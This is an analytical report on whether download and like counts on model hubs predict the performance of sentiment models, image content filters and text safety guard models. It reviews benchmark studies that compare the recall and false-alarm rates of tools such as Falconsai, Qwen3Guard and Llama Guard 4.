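If that is typical, it resembles a cascade in which hardly anyone ran the trial. Time pressure doesn't explain much of it, since only seven developers said it made them choose faster than they would like. More often, developers did not regard security as part of their job. The interviews also suggest causes other than popularity, as developers tended to settle on an early search result or a library their company already used. *How do people decide?* (Tanzil, Uddin and Barcomb, 2024) identifies six patterns in how 24 professionals choose libraries, so popularity probably matters much more to some developers than to others.

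### What happened when the numbers changed

Shen and colleagues tested whether inflating star and download counts, as described in the previous section, would attract real users. They randomly picked 100 of 622 new Python packages. People they knew starred all 100, and 25 of these also received purchased stars. The median gain over the untouched packages was 19 stars for the 75 packages without purchased stars and 69 for the 25 with them. One month later, and at four more checks over the next four months, neither group had significantly more downloads than the untouched packages.

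In the second experiment, the researchers added 100 downloads to each of 4,814 older and newer packages and left another 19,102 alone. The extra downloads did not lead to more downloads afterwards. The packages did not attract more activity on GitHub, such as reported problems or proposed changes, in either experiment.

These results are evidence against a strong effect in software, but they can't rule out a modest one. Downloads vary so much between packages that the experiments could detect only large changes in the average. The interventions were also small. One of Borges and Valente's respondents reported noticing only orders of magnitude, "hundreds vs thousands vs tens of thousands", and 69 extra stars would at best bring a new project to the low end of that scale. Shen and colleagues also don't establish that developers saw the download counts before choosing. A number on a project's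 page can influence only people who have already found the page, whereas Music Lab's second experiment also ranked songs by their counts.

Shen and colleagues chose new packages for the star experiment because stars should matter most when developers have little other information. They suggest that developers resist such cues because a bad package can break software or create security holes, which gives them a reason to look closely. They cite an earlier experiment on a social news site, where added upvotes raised later ratings in general but not for posts about IT.

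This explanation is less reassuring for safety classifiers. A faulty package often crashes, which exposes the fault, but poor recall doesn't make a classifier crash. Developers are as motivated to examine a classifier as a package, but less able to. According to the theory of persuasion that Shen and colleagues use, people rely on popularity most when they lack the motivation or the ability to examine something themselves.

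Language models, rather than people, may increasingly choose which tools to use. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) examined the libraries that language models pick when they write code, and found that most models favour mature libraries with a good reputation among developers. Popularity could affect these choices even if no one looks at a star count, because widely used libraries probably appear more often in the models' training text. Shen and colleagues propose giving coding agents the same choice of packages with different star counts, an experiment that would cost little and deceive no one.

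### Rival explanations

If popularity itself drives adoption, changing a tool's displayed popularity count should change people's choices even when the tool stays the same. The main alternative explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | What it predicts that popularity does not |
|---|---|
| Small size and speed | Teams with little computing power choose differently from teams with plenty, though both see the same counts |
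| Licence | Companies avoid a popular tool with restrictive terms, and start using it when the maker relaxes them |
| Known maker | A famous company's new release gains users while its count is still near zero |
| Preinstallation in a cloud catalogue | A cloud provider's customers use what it offers, whatever the tool's rank on the hub |
| Default in other software | Downloads rise and fall with the host program, and the tool has few likes for its downloads |

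The evidence that a model's size affects its adoption is fairly good. All of Jiang and colleagues' interviewees said that characteristics such as size affect whether they can deploy a model, and one said that most teams with few resources can't run the largest ones. Wu and colleagues predicted which of 66,909 models had the most downloads, and model size was the second most useful feature for doing so. But their data exclude repositories smaller than 300 MiB, so the smallest classifiers are missing.

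An unsuitable licence probably rules a tool out. Two of the interviewees wanted licences to be explicit for industry users. Mujahid and colleagues found no significant difference in licences between the most and least used packages, but every package in their npm comparison already had more than 100 others depending on it, so one that companies had rejected over its licence might never have entered the data. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* found that 91% of the licences were permissive, which may reflect a preference or the licences that most libraries have.

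The maker's name matters to some people. Jiang and colleagues' interviewees commonly picked models from companies such as Google and Meta because they expected carefully cleaned training data and easy adaptation. Some of Mujahid and colleagues' respondents also favoured packages backed by a large company. But a name is only useful if it is genuine. When Jiang and colleagues checked, Hugging Face had verified only 199 of 6,243 organisations, and the fake Privacy Filter later exploited this lack of verification.

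Defaults may explain much of the gap between downloads and likes. Wu and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between the two. Models with many downloads were more likely than others to have a listed software library that could load them, but the difference was negligible when popularity was measured by likes. This pattern would make sense if programs made many of the downloads, as with the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion. Cloud catalogues are harder to study from outside because the hub's count may not include their customers.

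These explanations can also combine with popularity. A famous maker or inclusion in another program can give a classifier its first 100,000 downloads, and the high count can then attract developers who have no interest in the maker or the other program. A study that compared only the final totals would overstate popularity's effect on the early users and might understate its effect on the later ones.

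### The missing experiment for safety classifiers

None of these studies tested how people choose a safety classifier. The evidence that popularity causes adoption of these classifiers comes from an experiment with songs, what developers say about other software, and 20 interviews about security libraries. Two field experiments found no effect from small changes in popularity. Popularity more plausibly determines which classifiers a developer tries than which one they keep, though these are the same for a developer who tries only one.

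A choice experiment could directly measure how popularity affects developers' choices. Shen and colleagues suggest showing developers invented package profiles that differ in stars, downloads and documentation. For safety classifiers, researchers could recruit developers who need a filter and show them a copy of a model hub listing several guards. They would randomly assign the download counts, makers' names, licences and sizes, then record which guards each developer opens, tests and finally picks. Just under 400 developers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share choosing a particular guard from 50% when its download count is low to 60% when it is high. Some pages could also show recall and false positive rates from an outside test, to see whether developers still favour guards with high download counts when they have better evidence.

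People may choose more or less carefully in a study than they do at work. Hugging Face could avoid that problem by repeating the Music Lab experiment on its own site. It would hide the counts on safety classifiers from a random half of its registered users, then compare which classifiers each half downloads and still uses months later. Unlike fake stars, hidden counts would not give anyone false information. The company would also need to randomise the order of search results separately, to distinguish developers who trust a high count from those who click on whatever comes first.

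## Do popular models on a hub perform better?

A developer who picks the most downloaded model loses little if the most downloaded models are also the best. To check whether they are, researchers have to run many models for one task on the same data and compare the ranking by score with the ranking by downloads. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) did this for sentiment analysis, which means deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. Their study is the most direct test of whether popular models on a hub perform better. It doesn't cover safety classifiers, but sentiment models do a similar job, since both give a text one of a few labels.

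### Testing 500 sentiment models

In August 2024, the team found 1,207 three-label sentiment models on Hugging Face and tested the 500 with the most downloads. The test texts came from public datasets of tweets, Amazon reviews and financial sentences. To sort the texts by difficulty, the team trained a standard language model on each dataset and tracked its confidence in the correct label. Texts counted as easy if confidence stayed high, ambiguous if it varied and hard if it stayed low. Some of the hard texts probably carry wrong labels. The financial dataset had too few ambiguous and hard texts to use.

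The team scored each model as published, and again after fine-tuning it (training it further) on the dataset in question. The score was F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 falls closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 give 0.45. A model with three labels has an F1 for each label, usually summarized as their average. Random guessing among three equally common labels scores about 0.33.

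Many of the models could have been trained on these public datasets, so the team also made a new dataset. They collected 16,000 comments, mostly on politics, from Reddit forums about ten Asian countries, and four students labelled 1,000 of them.

The table gives the rank correlation between popularity and F1. Figures of 0.09 or less in either direction could be due to chance.

| Test items | Downloads, as published | Likes, as published | Downloads, after fine-tuning | Likes, after fine-tuning |
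|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, easy | 0.27 | 0.16 | -0.09 | -0.14 |
| Tweets, ambiguous | 0.24 | 0.13 | -0.15 | -0.17 |
| Tweets, hard | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Reviews, easy | 0.26 | 0.14 | -0.13 | -0.18 |
| Reviews, ambiguous | 0.24 | 0.15 | -0.14 | -0.18 |
| Reviews, hard | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Financial sentences, easy | 0.20 | 0.19 | -0.07 | -0.07 |
| Reddit comments | 0.27 | 0.14 | not tested | not tested |

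More popular models did slightly better as published, and downloads predicted performance better than likes did. After fine-tuning, the correlation between popularity and performance was slightly negative except on hard items, so a developer who plans to fine-tune a model has even less reason to look at its downloads. Recently updated models did slightly worse, so sorting by date would not have helped.

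The models also scored much lower on new text. The F1 scores that their makers reported averaged 0.74, but the average on the Reddit comments was 0.41, not far above guessing.

### What a correlation of 0.27 is worth

Suppose a developer has to choose between two of these models and picks the one with more downloads. If popularity and performance follow a joint normal distribution (both can be rescaled to bell curves with a straight-line relationship between them), the chance of picking the better model is:

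chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

Here r is the ordinary correlation, which is about 0.28 when the rank correlation is 0.27. That gives a 59% chance, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With the Reddit figure of 0.14, choosing by likes would be right about 55% of the time.

These figures are averages over all pairs, and downloads are more informative when two models are far apart in the ranking. Under the same assumptions, the model ranked 50th of the 500 by downloads would beat the one ranked 450th about 70% of the time. The most downloaded model would beat about 73% of the others. Downloads can therefore help a developer avoid the worst models, but they help little in choosing between two with similar counts.

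### Flaws that raise or lower the correlation

The most serious flaw is that the team tested every model on English text, although eight of the 20 most downloaded models were built for Hebrew, Spanish, German, Arabic, Japanese, Russian or Korean. The paper's main example of a popular model that performs badly is a German one, which ranks 12th by downloads but 266th on easy tweets. Its score doesn't show how well it works on German text. Because such models are near the top of the download ranking, including them probably lowers the correlation between downloads and performance, and makes downloads look like a worse guide than they would be for someone comparing only English models.

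Other flaws probably raise the correlation. Some of the 500 are not sentiment models. Several have names that mark them as models for judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task that also has three labels. Most of these rank below 200th by downloads, and they would do badly on sentiment. Another 23% of the models have outputs with names like "LABEL_0" and no key, so a tester may have to guess which one means positive, and a wrong guess gives a good model a low score. Unpopular models tend to have thinner documentation, so wrong guesses would mostly lower their scores. Fine-tuning teaches every model the task and the order of the labels, which may be partly why the positive correlation disappeared.

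Some models also had an advantage because they had been trained on a dataset used in the test. When Kadasi and colleagues left out the models known to have this advantage, the correlation with downloads fell from 0.27 to 0.21 on easy tweets and from 0.20 to 0.11 on easy financial sentences. Undisclosed overlap could still inflate these figures, since only about 15% of the 500 models came with information about their training data. Overlap can't explain the correlation on the Reddit comments, though, because those were new.

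Using only the top 500 models could make the correlation look weaker or stronger. Leaving out one end of a range usually weakens a correlation, so it might be stronger across all 1,207 models. The 100 most downloaded models had over 99.99% of all downloads, and the other 400 had so few that a handful more could move a model many places in the ranking. This noise also weakens the correlation. However, many of the 400 look like practice runs, with names such as "testing_model" and "my_awesome_model", and one user uploaded more than a dozen numbered attempts. If popular models mainly outperform these, downloads could be an even weaker guide within the top 100, from which a developer is more likely to choose.

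The Reddit labels are noisy. The students' agreement was 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Researchers often want at least 0.67. Noisy labels lower the scores of good models and weaken the correlation. The team also used three popular models, including the most downloaded one, to select a balanced set of comments. This may have favoured those three slightly, but three models can't change a ranking of 500 much.

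Some of the flaws raise the measured correlation and others lower it, so the true value could be higher or lower than 0.27. Even if the correlation were 0.5, the more downloaded of two models would be the better one only 67% of the time.

The paper also claims that about 88% of makers overstate their models' performance, which its evidence doesn't support. Most makers had not described their test data in enough detail for the team to repeat the test, so the team compared each reported score with the model's score on a public dataset from a similar field. Distribution shift would produce lower scores on different data even if every maker had been honest. The 88% figure is therefore better evidence of how often scores fall on new data than of how often makers exaggerate.

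The drop from 0.74 to 0.41 is probably overstated for a similar reason. Only about a quarter of the 500 models had a reported F1 score that the team could use, but the Reddit test also included models with no reported score and models for other languages. Neither problem affects the correlation between popularity and performance.

### Better models that few people download

*Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) avoided some of these problems by comparing only models with a common ancestor. It tested over 2,000 models descended from four well-known language models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one each from Mistral and Meta's Llama. Models with the same ancestor cost about the same to run, so cost can't explain why people prefer one to another. The test had 2,500 questions on science, common sense, general knowledge, programming and mathematics.

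In every group and subject, the team found a rarely downloaded model that beat the popular ones. The most striking was a Llama model that answered 96.0% of the mathematics questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for the best official release. It came from NVIDIA, but even a famous maker's name had not made it popular. Of the 24 winners (one per group for each of five subjects and for overall performance), 19 had no performance figures on their pages, and only two had relevant ones.

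Kahana and colleagues correctly conclude that users do not reliably find the best models, but this is a weak test of whether popularity predicts performance. Downloads could be an excellent guide on average and still miss the best of several hundred models. The smaller gains may be partly luck, since the highest of several hundred scores on one test probably benefited from chance. The gain of 13 points on mathematics is too large to be luck, but it might come from training on similar questions.

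The same data show that popularity carries some information. Official releases had most of the downloads, and the best official release in each group scored far above a model picked at random:

| Group | Random model | Best official release | Best model found | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 58.8% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 89% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 59.9% | 78.3% | 79.1% | 96% |
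| Mistral, 7 billion | 43.1% | 55.6% | 69.6% | 47% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 60.1% | 71.3% | 74.7% | 77% |

The best model in each group outperforms a random one, and the last column shows how much of that gain a developer would get by using the official release. In three of the four groups, the official release gave over three-quarters of the gain without any testing. In the Mistral group, a developer would have got less than half, so the official release can't be relied on to give most of the gain.

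This is compatible with the weak correlation for sentiment models. Many uploaded models are poor or broken, so a well-known release easily beats a random one. Choosing between two reasonable models is harder, and an official release may be good because its maker has more resources rather than because many people download it.

### Popular models have fuller model cards

Popularity is much more closely related to documentation than to performance. Four annotators checked the model cards of Kadasi and colleagues' 500 models against the 39 items in Hugging Face's template. The share of items that a card fully covered had a rank correlation of 0.62 with downloads and 0.53 with likes, but at most 0.23 with F1. A complete card is therefore a poor sign that a model works well.

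Downloads had a correlation of 0.60 with basic details on the card, such as the maker, language and licence, but only 0.20 with details of how the maker had tested the model. About 74% of the cards had nothing on evaluation, and 96% had nothing on bias, risks and limitations.

Larger studies agree that popular models have better cards. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) reports higher documentation scores for the 1,000 most downloaded models than for the 1,000 least downloaded. Wu and colleagues compared the top tenth of their models by downloads with the bottom four-fifths. The popular models' cards had a median of 451 words, against 234 for the others, and contained more code examples and more links to papers and GitHub. But the two groups overlapped a lot. Card length differed the most, yet if one model were picked at random from each group, the popular one would have the longer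 card only about 65% of the time.

Wu and colleagues combined 26 features of models and their pages, and could tell a popular model from an unpopular one in 86% of pairs. They left out the models in between, which makes the task easier, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 59% for sentiment models. They didn't measure how well any model performs, but they did check whether each model's metadata included test results. Popular models were about as likely to include them as unpopular ones.

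Better documentation could attract users, or makers could write more once a model has users. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, tried to separate these explanations. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The team then compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

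The results were inconsistent. In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 48%, while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the other batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as for the untouched models. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving hid an effect in the larger batch, but the three weeks after the smaller batch went online also included Thanksgiving. The study is weak evidence that a better card attracts users. If it does, downloads can rise without any change in performance, because the new cards did not change the models.

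A fuller card would still be useful if it described a model's weaknesses, but most cards don't. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025) scanned the cards of 456,545 usable models on Hugging Face and found evaluation details for 15.9% and risks or limitations for 2.2%. In a closer analysis of 7,092 models, those with more likes were slightly more likely to have documented risks, but this result depended on how the team transformed the data. The link with evaluation was much stronger, as models with a documented evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of having documented risks.

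Chakraborti and colleagues examined 789 language models that had entered a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, and found that the more accurate models were less likely to have documented risks. A model whose accuracy was one standard deviation higher had 53% lower odds of having documented risks, after the team accounted for size, maker and other differences. The exact figure is uncertain because only about 69 of the models had any risks documented. The team suspects that competing for rank draws developers' attention away from risks. A developer choosing a model can't assume that the maker of a high-scoring one has looked for its weaknesses, or that a model without listed risks has none.

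### From sentiment models to safety classifiers

Several of these problems probably apply to safety classifiers too. These classifiers appear on the same hub with the same popularity counts, and their makers fill in the same kind of model card. A popular guard model can enforce a policy that its adopter doesn't want, just as a popular German model can be useless for English text. Scores are also likely to fall when a safety classifier is used on text unlike its training data, as they did for the sentiment models on Reddit.

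The 0.27 figure does not carry over to guard models. They mostly come from a few large companies and research institutes, so there are fewer practice uploads for a popular guard to outperform. Downloads could therefore be an even weaker guide to performance for guards than for sentiment models. Errors are also easier to notice in sentiment analysis. A developer who sees an angry review labelled "positive" can switch to another model, and over time this should make better models more popular. A guard's misses are much harder to see, so they are less likely to reduce its popularity.

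A similar study of guards would also need a different score. The team chose the Reddit comments to make the three sentiments about equally common, but harmful messages are usually rare, and two guards with the same F1 on a balanced test can produce very different numbers of false alarms in use. The study would have to compare downloads with recall at a fixed false positive rate. It would also have to use prompts from people trying to get past the filter, which sentiment models seldom face.

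A study of whether popular guards perform better would also need to test many of them. With the 14 that Harsh and colleagues tested, a rank correlation must be above about 0.54 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.27, a study would need about 105 guards.

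## How do widely used safety classifiers fare in outside tests?

Nobody has tested 105 safety classifiers on the same data. Outside tests cover between three and 19 each, too few to establish how popularity relates to quality. But they can show how some popular tools perform and whether those tools rank in the same order across tests. For one image filter, downloads, the maker's claims and an outside result can be compared using public data.

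### The Falconsai image filter

Hugging Face counted 50.8 million downloads of Falconsai's filter for sexual images in the four weeks to 14 February 2025. In *UAE AI model tops 50 million monthly downloads* (2025), Middle East AI News ranked it sixth on the hub and took the number as a sign of "community trust in the developer". By mid-2026, monthly downloads had fallen 88% to 6.2 million. Most of the drop probably reflects changes in who was downloading the filter and how often their machines did so, since its quality is unlikely to have fallen that much.

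The model card, Falconsai's *Fine-Tuned Vision Transformer (ViT) for NSFW Image Classification*, gives an accuracy of 98.04% on private data. Multiplying the test's listed running time by its speed gives 16,000 images, a fifth of the roughly 80,000 that Falconsai collected, so the company probably set aside part of its own collection for testing. The filter got about 314 images wrong, but the card doesn't separate misses from false alarms or define "nsfw".

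*KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, March 2026) reports a test of the filter on 1,054 images, 683 unsafe and 371 safe. The filter flagged 305 images, 278 of them correctly (91.15% precision), and missed 405 unsafe ones (40.70% recall). Its accuracy was 59.0%, lower than the 64.8% that flagging every image would have scored.

The high precision depends on nearly two-thirds of the test images being unsafe. The table shows what precision would be for a service where 1% of images are unsafe, calculated with the formula from the first section and the error rates implied by the published scores.

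| Image filter | Recall | False positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falconsai | 40.7% | 7.3% | 91.2% | 5.3% |
| AdamCodd | 67.8% | 28.8% | 81.2% | 2.3% |
| Freepik | 76.1% | 21.3% | 86.8% | 3.5% |
| NudeNet | 78.2% | 50.7% | 74.0% | 1.5% |
| KidsNanny, image stage only | 89.0% | 35.8% | 82.1% | 2.4% |

If 100 of a service's 10,000 images were unsafe, Falconsai's filter would catch 41 of them and wrongly flag about 720 of the other 9,900.

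Falconsai had the lowest recall of the five but also the fewest false alarms. Its sample code picks whichever of the two labels scores higher, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. Panchal and colleagues ran every filter at its default settings, so their results don't show whether Falconsai's filter would match Freepik's at a lower threshold. A developer who installs it unchanged can expect it to miss more than half of unsafe images of this kind.

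The false positive rate depends on which safe images are in the test. The 1,054 images come from the sexual category of *UnsafeBench*, a public benchmark. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) found its images by searching for unsafe keywords, so even the safe ones tend to resemble unsafe ones. Panchal and colleagues also tried the filters on 11,685 photographs without people, and each filter passed about 99% of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, Falconsai's precision at 1% prevalence would be about 29% instead of 5.3%. Most services would probably fall between these figures, depending on how many of their harmless pictures show people on beaches or in underwear.

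### How far to trust the Falconsai result

Panchal and colleagues work for Vartit Technology, which makes KidsNanny, the most accurate product in their test. They acknowledge this conflict of interest in the paper. They had a motive to choose a test that suited their product, but little reason to make Falconsai look worse than Freepik or NudeNet.

The benchmark and Falconsai may also define "unsafe" differently. The benchmark's labels follow OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E, while Falconsai's definition is unknown. Some of the 405 misses may be pictures that are normal under Falconsai's definition. But for the filter to have a recall of 90% under that definition, about 374 of the 405 would have to be normal. That is possible but would be surprising for a filter advertised for explicit images.

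The benchmark's labels are imperfect. Three of its authors labelled the images, and their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 25 of the unsafe images, the harm was mainly in text within the picture, which an image-only filter isn't built to read. Excluding those images would raise Falconsai's recall to at most 42%.

Settings can also change a score a lot. Google's team reported an F1 of 64.2% for ShieldGemma 2 on the benchmark's sexual category, but Panchal and colleagues measured 76.7%. The higher score does not necessarily make the model more useful to an adopter, because in their test ShieldGemma 2 caught 94% of unsafe images but also flagged about nine in ten safe ones.

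Given these doubts, 40.7% is an uncertain estimate of the filter's recall in use. The 98% figure is no better, because it comes from Falconsai's own images and doesn't measure recall.

### What the 2024 audits found

Two audits from 2024 provide context for the Falconsai figures, although neither tested that filter. Qu and colleagues tested five older image filters and three general-purpose vision models on 10,146 images. Four of the older filters covered sexual content, and their F1 scores on it ranged from 0.62 to 0.79.

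The widely used safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion scored at the top of that range, while NudeNet scored at the bottom, even though researchers often used it to check image generators. These two results are weak evidence about popularity in general, but they show that a widely used filter can score relatively well or poorly.

The Stable Diffusion checker also did worse on AI-generated images, the kind it was built to screen, with an F1 of 0.73 compared with 0.83 on real images. Qu and colleagues traced many errors to artistic styles and grids of several small images, both of which are common in generated pictures. To check this, they turned real unsafe images into oil paintings and grids, and the filters generally made more mistakes as the changes became stronger. This matters for Falconsai because just over half of the benchmark's unsafe images are AI-generated, and the card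 doesn't say whether the filter's training images included any generated ones.

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, measured only false alarms. They tested three filters that researchers were already using on ordinary photographs, which they treated as safe. One filter flagged only one of 11,685 images without people. On web photographs of people, it flagged 18.5% of those showing women and 0.7% of those showing men. Many of the women were playing sports, eating or posing for the camera. The Stable Diffusion checker had a smaller gap, flagging 5.5% of the same photographs of women and 4.1% of those of men.

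An excellent result on pictures without people is therefore weak evidence of how well a filter handles pictures with them. Panchal and colleagues' 99% comes from the same collection of photographs without people, so the 29% precision estimated from it may be too optimistic for a service where people share photographs of themselves. Leu and colleagues didn't measure recall, partly because they lacked reliable collections of explicit images, so their audit can show that a filter raises too many false alarms but can't show whether it catches enough explicit images.

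### Fourteen guard models on one test set

Guard models for text have had more outside testing. Harsh and colleagues compared 14 of them on the set of 79,331 items described in the first section. The four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, at 84%, compared with 33% for Llama Guard 4 and 25% for the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard. If that ranking were reliable, a developer who chose a guard because Meta or OpenAI made it would have made a poor choice.

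The table adds false positive rates calculated from the published precision and recall, and splits recall by the source of the labels. The automatic labels come from the Perspective API, an online service that scores text for toxicity, and the human labels come from the BeaverTails dataset.

| Guard model | Recall | False positive rate | Recall, automatic labels | Recall, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
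| Qwen Guard | 84% | 46% | 80% | 95% |
| Nemotron Safety | 77% | 31% | 73% | 88% |
| WildGuard | 74% | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| MD-Judge | 71% | 31% | 62% | 94% |
| Granite Guardian | 69% | 25% | 62% | 86% |
| DynaGuard | 67% | 24% | 59% | 85% |
| DuoGuard | 64% | 24% | 56% | 83% |
| EthicalEye | 60% | 36% | 71% | 31% |
| PoliteGuard | 59% | 54% | 61% | 52% |
| GuardReasoner | 51% | 22% | 40% | 82% |
| ShieldGemma | 45% | 12% | 38% | 65% |
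| Llama Guard 4 | 33% | 11% | 22% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 25% | 7% | 20% | 36% |
| MetaHateBERT | 16% | 10% | 18% | 10% |

A chart in the paper implies higher false positive rates for most of the guards, but the paper's tables match one another and the rates above.

Guards that caught more harmful text usually also flagged more harmless text. Across the 14 guards, recall and false positive rate have a rank correlation of 0.73, so ranking by recall largely ranks the guards by how readily they flag anything. Qwen Guard had the highest recall but wrongly flagged nearly half of the safe items.

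Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. That priority is reasonable for some products, but a program that flagged everything would rank first. F1 only partly solves this problem. Because 54.7% of the items are unsafe, flagging everything would earn an F1 score of 70.7%, higher than eight of the 14 guards.

The test was also poorly suited to some of the tools. PoliteGuard classifies text by politeness, and the team counted "impolite" as unsafe. MetaHateBERT detects only hate speech. GuardReasoner is designed to reason before giving a verdict, but the team asked it for a one-word answer.

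### How automatic labels affected the result

Perspective's scores determined the labels of 67,521 items, or 85% of the total, including every safe item. Harsh and colleagues labeled a text unsafe if the highest of its seven toxicity scores was above 0.5. On these items, the test therefore measures agreement with another automatic classifier. If Perspective misses a veiled threat and a guard correctly flags it, the test counts the guard's answer as a false alarm.

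The cut-off matters because many texts score close to it. The team's counts at different cut-offs show that 37,513 of the 67,521 texts (56%) scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and that 79% of the supposedly safe texts scored above 0.3. Qwen Guard's high false positive rate therefore comes mostly from borderline text, and the classifier would probably raise fewer false alarms on plainly harmless messages.

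Harsh and colleagues repeated the test with cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7. Qwen Guard had the highest recall at every cut-off, but its precision fell from 97% at 0.3 to 34% at 0.7, even though the messages and the guard's answers stayed the same.

These labels may have a further problem. Each text has an opening and a continuation, and the team averaged Perspective's scores for the two parts. According to the paper, the guards classified only prompts. If they received only the openings, some labels depend on text that the guards weren't given.

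Perspective's focus on rude and insulting language partly explains Llama Guard 4's low score. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* describes categories such as erotica, false information about elections and encouraging self-harm, but none of the guard's 14 categories covers swearing or ordinary insults. Llama Guard 4 caught 12% of the profanity and 19% of the harassment in the test, but 81% of the violent content. It is a poor choice for a product that needs to block insults, but may be adequate for one that only needs to stop requests for help with violence.

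Llama Guard 4's recall is 22% with automatic labels and 63% with human labels, but nine of the other guards still did better. Recall for gpt-oss-safeguard rises less, from 20% to 36%. The automatic labels therefore can't fully explain either guard's poor result. But all the human-labelled items that the team kept are unsafe, so that part of the test measures recall without penalizing guards for flagging too much.

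### The "controversial" setting

Harsh and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, the model's recall would have fallen from 84.0% to 46.8%, and it would have ranked 10th instead of first.

The difference is much smaller in balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of safe items that a guard passes. Qwen Guard scores 69.0% (seventh of the 14) if "controversial" counts as unsafe and 69.9% (fifth) if it counts as safe. Nemotron Safety is first with 73.0%. The setting mostly changes how readily Qwen Guard flags text and has little effect on how well it separates harmful text from harmless text.

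At 10th place by recall, Qwen Guard would catch 46.8% of the unsafe items and wrongly flag 6.9% of the safe ones. The four guards below it, ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 4, gpt-oss-safeguard and MetaHateBERT, would each have a lower recall and a higher false positive rate. That comparison is stronger evidence for Qwen Guard than its first place, because it doesn't depend on how one weighs misses against false alarms.

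Adopters face the same choice. The documentation page *Qwen3Guard*, for Mozilla.ai's guardrail software, describes a "strict" option that decides whether controversial messages pass. Two products could therefore use the same guard and have very different recall.

### Did gpt-oss-safeguard get the policy it needs?

A fair test of gpt-oss-safeguard must supply the written policy it relies on. Harsh and colleagues gave it policies for the categories in their test, so a missing policy doesn't explain its 25% recall. But they didn't publish the wording or explain how they matched policies to items, so other researchers can't tell whether the model followed the policies poorly or the policies were a poor match for Perspective's labels.

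OpenAI's own figures are much higher than the 38.0% that the smaller model scored in Harsh and colleagues' test. The *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives the larger, 120-billion-parameter model an F1 of 82.9% on the company's 2022 moderation data and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a public set of real chatbot prompts. OpenAI used its internal policies for the test on its moderation data, which probably made the task easier because the labels also came from OpenAI.

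Some outside evidence also favours the model. *Binary safety classification on Nemotron Query*, a table on the aggregator site Wizwand, gives the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard an F1 of 83, compared with 81 for the same size of Qwen3Guard and 68 for Llama Guard 4. The table doesn't include the policy or other settings, so it is weak evidence that gpt-oss-safeguard is better, but it does show that Harsh and colleagues' ranking can reverse on other data.

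*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, includes the full policy that the company wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard. Under this policy, a request for a steamy romance scene between consenting adults is safe, but Harsh and colleagues treat sexual content as one of their eight unsafe categories. A guard that followed Artificial Analysis' policy perfectly could therefore lose marks in Harsh and colleagues' test for labelling the same request safe.

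### Do other tests give the same order?

GuardBench, a benchmark by Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez, combines 40 safety datasets, and its leaderboard ranks 15 guard models. IBM's Granite Guardian models hold the top four places, and Google's two ShieldGemma models are near the bottom. The leaderboard doesn't include Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 or gpt-oss-safeguard, so it can't confirm the most striking results of the 14-model test.

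Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, collected more than 150 policy documents from areas such as social media, finance, law and cybersecurity. They had language models write messages that break the rules and similar messages that don't, then tested 19 guards on these messages.

Five of the guard families in Harsh and colleagues' test also appear in at least one of the other two tests. The table gives their F1 scores. Those from Kang and colleagues are unweighted averages across 12 areas. The tests contain different shares of harmful text, so the order within each column is more informative than the scores.

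| Guard model | Harsh and colleagues | GuardBench, English prompts | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 73.4 | not listed | 72.1 |
| Granite Guardian | 72.6 (version 3.3, 8 billion) | 90.1 (version 3.1, 8 billion) | 74.7 (5 billion) |
| MD-Judge | 72.0 (second version) | 86.1 (first version) | 74.4 (second version) |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 58.6 | 77.2 | 6.1 |
| Llama Guard | 46.8 (version 4) | 82.5 (version 3) | 45.9 (version 4) |

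The tests broadly agree on which classifiers do better. WildGuard, Granite Guardian and MD-Judge outperformed ShieldGemma and Llama Guard in every test that included them.

The order within each group varies. WildGuard leads the other two guards in its group in Harsh and colleagues' test but trails them in Kang and colleagues'. ShieldGemma beats Llama Guard in one column and loses to it in the other two, once by almost 40 points. The rank correlation between Harsh and colleagues' scores for the five guards and Kang and colleagues' is 0.6. That could easily be chance, because with five guards only perfect agreement is statistically significant.

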